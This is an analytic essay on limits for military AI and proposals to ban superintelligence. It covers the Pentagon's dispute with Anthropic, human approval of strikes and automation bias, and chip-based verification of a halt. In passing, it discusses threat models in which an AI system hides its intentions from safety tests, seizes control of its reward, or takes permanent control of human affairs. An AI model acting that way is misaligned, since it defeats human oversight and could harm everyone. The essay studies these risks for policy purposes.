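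Seven weeks before Bessent's interview, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). He also argued that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had made precise strikes affordable for many more forces. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that a four-star officer will lead the command and each service will have a component, but the Pentagon doesn't expect to create it until about a year after the announcement.

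The plan doesn't contradict the understanding with Xi, because autonomous systems can carry supplies or look for mines, and even armed ones can wait for a person's approval. But the command would give the military many more machines that could attack without approval if somebody changed a setting. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that would protect human judgment and skills as the military adopts AI, but Congress hasn't passed either of them.

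### Two uses that Anthropic refused

In the United States, the dispute over who may set such a limit has gone to court. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

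These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the military used its model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two.

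In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for national defence, but objected that today's models aren't reliable enough for them (Amodei, 2026). He had offered to work with the department on reliability, and said it hadn't accepted. He objected to AI surveillance of Americans on principle. The government can legally buy records of their movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble these into a picture of any person's life. He therefore thought that lawful surveillance could go further than a democracy should.

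Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its contractors, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March.

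The department's case rests mainly on a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights. He also doubted that the software would keep working when the department needed it, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

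The worry behind this is reasonable. If a model refuses an order in the middle of an operation, soldiers may die, and an army can't make plans that depend on a supplier's changing moral views. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a company may criticise the government or refuse to work with it, but the department needs certainty from a supplier it depends on. AFPI is a Trump-aligned think tank.

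NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the dispute was less about any planned weapon than about who decides how Claude may be used. It is odd for an unelected company to set limits on an army, but Congress, which could set them, hasn't.

### Two courts, two laws

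The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases. It won one and lost the other.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does a supply chain risk require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No |
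| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She pointed out that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security just before the designation, and that the department was still pursuing a contract just after it. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a model already in military use. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier, but found that it couldn't impose such broad penalties without evidence that the company would sabotage its product.

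The appeals court read the 2018 law more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department will need new versions, so it could reasonably fear that one would refuse a task the department considered necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court didn't dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law.

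Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Seventeen former security officials made a similar argument in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They said developers can't promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

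The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, including by the full appeals court, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

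Anthropic kept this limit even though it stood to lose much more than the $200 million agreement, since Hegseth had tried to forbid every defence contractor to do any business with it. In the same week, the company gave up its pledge to pause training. One difference is that the military limit ruled out two uses for one customer, whereas a pause could have stopped the company's main work. But the refusal binds only Anthropic, so the department can build an autonomous weapon with another company's model, as Hegseth had said in the meeting.

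The appeals court's reasoning could also affect goal restrictions. A developer might train a military model to stop after ninety days, or to refuse to pick human targets. That would be safer than a contract clause, because the customer couldn't simply ignore it. But the majority accepted this kind of influence over a model's function as a ground for exclusion. If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military customers has a reason not to build in such limits.

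### What a person needs in order to decide

The phrase "a human in the loop" usually means that a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. Either arrangement can fail if the person lacks the time, information or authority to prevent an attack.

Suppose twenty drones each find a possible target every ten minutes, and one officer has to approve every strike. She receives 120 requests an hour, or one every thirty seconds. To spend five minutes on each, the unit would need ten officers. If the targets usually disappear after two minutes, even ten officers would be too slow, and their commander would be tempted to let the drones attack without approval.

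A person can also have the final say and still follow the machine. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwait-Iraq border, killing both crew. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, the soldiers had about a minute to decide. They lacked the communications equipment for a wider picture of the airspace, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had the authority to hold fire, and the inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

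Experiments have found the same kind of deference when no one was in danger. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without an aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, most of its users followed it, even though other instruments that they knew to be accurate showed the mistake.

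The students in the simulator weren't officers, and nobody would have died if they were wrong. People also don't always defer to AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training may therefore help, though a short course could conceivably increase over-reliance.

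Human approval prevents fewer mistaken strikes the more officers defer to the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system recommends 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. An officer who catches 90% of the errors approves 2 wrong targets, while one who catches a third approves about 13. Both comply with a rule that a human must approve every strike, and an inspector can't tell them apart from the log because every target has a signature beside it. To measure the difference, the army would have to slip known false targets into the requests during exercises and count how many each officer rejects.

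Formal authority isn't enough if refusing is risky for the person who refuses. If the officer rejects a correct recommendation, an enemy launcher may survive and fire, and everyone will know whose decision it was, whereas if she approves a wrong one, perhaps nobody will ever find out. She also gets little practice at saying no, since 980 of the system's 1,000 recommendations are right. As the system improves, her refusals will more often be mistakes, and her superiors may start to question whether she is needed.

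### From weapons to plans

Today's autonomous weapons are nowhere near superintelligent. A drone that hits the wrong truck may kill several people, but it can't stop its owner from grounding the fleet. Cohen's argument about agents that take control of their reward doesn't apply to such a drone. States can also learn from these accidents, whereas they might not be able to learn from losing control of a superintelligent planner. Learning from weapons accidents may still be slow and deadly. Liao expects mistakes to kill people repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider.

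Armies face the same kind of pressure to loosen this limit, though. An army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't, just as a health authority that checks every truck may fall behind a neighbouring city. Each side also has trouble checking whether the other keeps to the limit. An inspector can count drones, but whether they wait for a human may depend on a line of software that an army can change overnight. A rule that drones must wait is therefore harder to verify than a ban on building them, and the states in Geneva haven't managed to agree on binding rules of either kind.

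These limits fall short of a ban on real-world planning, because all of them would let an AI system plan a campaign as long as people make the decisions to attack. The Geneva talks concern selecting and attacking targets, and Bessent's narrower version concerns launching a major operation. Anthropic's statement lists "operational planning" among the military uses of Claude that the company supports.

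That is sensible while military staff can check the plan. Suppose a superintelligent system proposes a six-month campaign that depends on how three governments and forty enemy commanders will react and how two currencies will move. The general has a week to study the plan, access to every report and full authority to refuse. She still can't tell whether the plan is good, and her only alternative is a plan her own staff wrote. If she signs, a human has launched the operation, which is what Bessent said the two leaders require.

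## Proposals to ban superintelligence

If nobody built a system able to write a plan that a general can't check, no general would have to sign one. Several people and organisations therefore want to forbid superintelligence itself, whatever its intended use. This capability restriction goes further than a ban on planning agents because it would also rule out a superintelligence that only answers questions.

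### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a narrower ban that would allow some oracles. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. He would forbid systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Autonomy here means independence of action, including flexible planning over long periods. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it performs them.

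The table applies his rule to three examples from Keep The Future Human, to an oracle, and to two versions of the cholera system:

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No | Allowed |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No | Allowed |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Superhuman oracle on every subject | No | Yes | Yes | Allowed with great care |
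| System that runs only the city's chlorine pumps | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed with great care |
| System that runs the whole cholera response for years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Forbidden |

The oracle is the hardest case, because a short program that turns its answers into actions would give it the autonomy it lacks. Aguirre wants hard caps on the computation a system uses in training and while running, so that no system becomes too powerful or works too fast. These caps would help somewhat. Searching a billion plans would take a billion queries to the oracle, which the cap on computation while running could prevent, but that cap would do less against a clever search that needed only a thousand queries.

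Enforcing the caps would require developers to measure and report all the computation they use. Aguirre also proposes that manufacturers build security features into AI chips, similar to those in phones. Only a handful of companies make these chips, so governments could check compliance through the supply chain.

Under his liability rules, anyone who developed a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would have to pay for any harm it caused even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. A safe harbour would protect developers of more limited systems from this rule, so a company could lower its legal risk by leaving out autonomy.

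Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, though, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $10 billion. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Preventing the largest disasters therefore has to depend mostly on the caps, and liability is more useful for systems that could cause ordinary harm.

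### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, Aguirre's institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

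The two conditions make the ban temporary in principle, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether they had been met. Its brevity made it easy for people with different reasons to sign, and it left the definition, enforcement and treaty to others. A 2023 open letter had called for a much smaller step, a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading companies didn't pause. A bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted in March 2026 quoted both texts and would have stopped construction of new AI data centres.

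The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. About 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured the present approach of fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and the 64% combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop for good. Respondents also had nothing to lose by their answers. But even if the poll were off by a large margin, supporters of the present approach would still be a small minority.

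Voters seem to care about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, though some of them may have been thinking of electricity bills.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would turn the idea into criminal law. The bill would outlaw any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. The second covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, which the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes as being able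 to plan and carry this out. The second definition is close to the test in the 2024 proposal, but it concerns what a system could plan rather than what its designers built it to do.

Sanders and Casar changed their first definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, describes a ban on AI that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks. By 23 September the wording was "exceeds" and "most domains", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. The earlier wording might have covered some existing models, which arguably match people on a broad range of tasks. The later wording still doesn't specify which people a model must exceed, and a model could beat an average adult in most domains long before it beat the best specialist in each.

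The bill would also ban systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive people, modify the system's own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could develop, fund, possess or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

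A separate pause would apply to advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to impose extra safety duties. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause, or release any that weren't already public. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. A president who opposed the law could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts unfilled, but might instead choose not to enforce it.

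After the pause, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing anything. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it unusable. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If Cohen and his colleagues are right, that destruction could come too late, and the ban on precursors would matter more.

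Company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, as well as the assets and intellectual property involved. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Some employees at the affected companies support the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take that gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

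Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both are still in committee. They will lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### How inspectors would check a halt

A national ban needs inspectors who can visit companies, and an international ban needs a way for rival states to verify each other's compliance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked on this more than most organizations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, argues that governments should first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments could build this capacity before agreeing on whether to use it.

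MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies mainly on controlling chips. States would count the specialised chips that factories produce, trace those already sold, and gather the chips in registered data centres, where inspectors would monitor their use. Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in such a centre, and no one could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model.

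The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would do about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year and need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could hide 16 chips in an office but couldn't quickly train a forbidden model with them.

Counting has to be accurate, however. If a country has a million chips and its inspectors lose track of 2% of them, those 20,000 chips could do 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. Inspectors would therefore also need other evidence, such as factory records, unusual demand for electricity, satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and reports from employees about secret projects.

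Inspectors can easily verify that a data centre has been switched off, but it is much harder to verify that a running one is doing only permitted work, because the same chips can serve a chatbot, simulate a protein or train a new model. Inspectors could measure how much data the chips exchange, since large training runs need fast connections between them, or repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. Companies and armies would resist showing a rival's inspectors what they compute, so engineers would have to design checks that reveal violations and little else.

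The most serious technical objection is that better algorithms keep reducing the hardware a developer needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years, so a model that takes 16 chips five years to train today would then take the same chips about a month.

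A limit lasts longer the further it is below the dangerous level. Nobody knows what that level is, but suppose superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations with today's methods. A fixed limit of 10²⁴ would leave a margin of 10,000, which would last until better algorithms had halved the computation needed about 13 times, or about nine years. If AI systems doubled the speed of algorithmic research, the margin would last half as long.

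Governments could lower the limit as methods improve, and the Sanders bill would require the secretary of the new department to adjust its threshold every year. A halt would also slow this improvement, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. MIRI's draft also restricts some research on algorithms. This is a logical response to improving methods, but it would be the hardest part for inspectors to check, because a few mathematicians can develop a new idea in an office, without anything as expensive or visible as a chip factory.

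### The Soviet biological weapons programme

States have already tried to ban a technology that small teams could hide. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty but, soon after signing, greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

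In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak from the plant but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. In 1992, after the violation had lasted about twenty years, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

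The convention had no inspectors and no organisation to investigate violations, and it did not require states to open suspicious sites. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The rules also allowed work on dangerous germs for protection and other peaceful purposes, so the laboratories could plausibly explain much of their equipment.

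The lack of inspections also hurt states that complied. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still secretly working on theirs. The United States had no convincing way to show that it had stopped, so its compliance gave the Soviet Union little reason to stop too.

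A ban on superintelligence would be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons, as long as dangerous training needs large data centres. A fermenter for anthrax fits in an ordinary factory, while tens of thousands of AI chips use as much electricity as a town. If the hardware shrinks enough, verification becomes about as hard as it was for biological weapons.

### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

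Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect fear of sabotage to deter states from building a superintelligence even without a treaty. A country that built one might use it to dominate its rivals or might lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten them. The three argue that a rival would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. It might start by corrupting the training software and go as far as bombing the data centre. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

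This approach has one advantage over the Biological Weapons Convention, since a state that catches a violation doesn't need the Security Council's permission to respond. But a saboteur needs much of the same information as an inspector and has to get it by spying. Mistakes are also more dangerous, because bombing a wrongly suspected medical data centre may start a war, while inspecting it would only take up an afternoon of the owner's time.

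Sabotage also becomes less effective as algorithms improve and developers need fewer chips. A state can see and attack a huge data centre, but not a few hundred chips hidden in a basement. The threat of sabotage also applies only to projects that frighten a rival, so it doesn't protect people from a superintelligence that several powerful states build together, or from gradual progress that never looks alarming enough to attack. Barnett and Scher treat a world where sabotage restrains AI development as one possible future, but they prefer a coordinated halt.

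### Slowing down without stopping

Other proposals would let developers continue, but slowly enough for safety work to catch up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and principles for legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his main proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if they found it unsafe. Evaluators inside the companies would have nearly the same access as employees.

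Amodei also suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The delay has little effect while people do most of the work and a large effect if AI makes each step very fast. With a wait of 90 days, it would change the number of generations a year as follows:

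| Time to build a successor | Generations a year without a wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 3.7 |

The rule would allow only about four generations a year, however fast the systems worked. But it would not limit how much better each generation was than the last, and a company could keep using its older model for research while it waited. Four very large improvements could still lead to a superintelligence within a year.

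Amodei rejects a ban because he thinks stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI's benefits, doesn't want authoritarian states to get there first, and believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic withdrew a more formal version of that promise in February, so readers have some reason to trust this one less. He also reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

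Casar replied that blog posts are nice but "laws are better", and again called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can recognise the last safe step in AI development. Amodei's plan keeps most of the benefits and stops development in time if testers can recognise that step. But if a capable system can hide what it would do, as Cohen argues, the tests will be least reliable when they are most needed, and a ban that stops development well short of the danger is safer.

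### Lost benefits

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the proposed ban a "profound mistake". In the statement from ITIF (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. People who are ill now may die before delayed treatments arrive. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million deaths that it could have prevented.

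Proponents would weigh the harm of delay against the extinction risk it could avert. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. On these figures, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points, and a ban of about 13 years is worth it if it reduces the risk by one percentage point. Someone who thought a safe superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths would accept a delay of less than three years for the same one-point reduction. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, if waiting does lower the risk.

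Aguirre sees an alternative to superintelligence. He would give biologists and doctors powerful tools and let "AI-empowered humans" try first. Casar, too, says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. This answer is convincing for work that narrow systems can do, but weaker for the bill as written, which would stop new training of all the largest general models, including those that doctors use, for as long as the pause lasted.

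### An unclear definition

Reason uses the sponsors' own statements to argue against the bill. When Sanders and Casar presented it, they said that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are precursor traits, so by the sponsors' account the bill would make existing systems illegal to possess, although they describe it as a ban on something that doesn't exist yet.

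This is a serious problem in a criminal law. A person acts recklessly if she knows of a substantial risk and ignores it. An engineer who trains a large model today knows that it may speed up research, but she can't know beforehand by how much, or whether a court will call that "greatly". Reason also points out that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, though Casar names it as a main target.

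Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a law meant to stop superintelligence before it exists, because a definition that covered only a finished superintelligence would apply too late. Congress could reduce the problem by naming tests, such as how much faster a laboratory works with the system than without it, and by letting the department apply them before anyone faced prison. METR has begun to make estimates of this kind. In November, it concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration.

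### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that policy should not be based on the scenario behind the ban, in which a machine suddenly outperforms everyone and takes over. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly, because hospitals, courts and factories take decades to reorganise around a new tool. They also expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, liability and restricted access.

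Drastic measures would then do harm. To stop dangerous AI from spreading, a government would have to restrict who may have powerful models, monitor a great deal of computing, and concentrate the technology in a few approved companies. Society would depend on those companies, fewer outside researchers could find their mistakes, and a single failure would affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, such as better defences against hacking and disease, which would help whatever AI turns out to do.

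If these critics are right, a ban limited to superintelligence would do little harm, since it would forbid something that nobody was about to build. Most of the harm they fear would come from the enforcement measures: the pause, the chip registers, and the rule on precursors. Their criticism therefore applies more to the Sanders bill, which contains such measures, than to the one-sentence Statement.

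If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, resilience might not be enough. A city can recover from a cyberattack and defend itself better next time, but it can't recover from a superintelligent planner that takes permanent control on its first attempt. Slow adoption by hospitals is also weak evidence of how fast AI companies improve their own models, since these companies can adopt a new system on the day it is finished. The acceleration METR measured took place at these companies, but it concerns well-specified tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that most of the world's work isn't well specified.

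### Where governments stood in late 2026

President Trump opposes a ban. In September he told the UN General Assembly that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so in official American usage a ban on superintelligence could mean a ban on all AI. His Executive Order 14409 rules out the mandatory licences for new models that the Sanders bill would require.

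Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning against China. Some critics of the bill, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause unless China agrees to one too. The bill would make an international ban an aim of American foreign policy, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on one. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

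The U.S. and China agreed in September to hold an official dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The understanding Trump and Xi reached in November concerns who makes military decisions. It doesn't limit what either country may build, and neither government has proposed letting the other inspect its data centres.

Congress has become more favourable to regulation. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda on its first day in control. But not every Democrat supports a ban, and even groups that worry about superintelligence hesitate to support one. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors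 but called for "a more measured approach".

Trump could also veto the bill. To override him, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, they would be about 31 Republicans short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Casar has therefore suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support.
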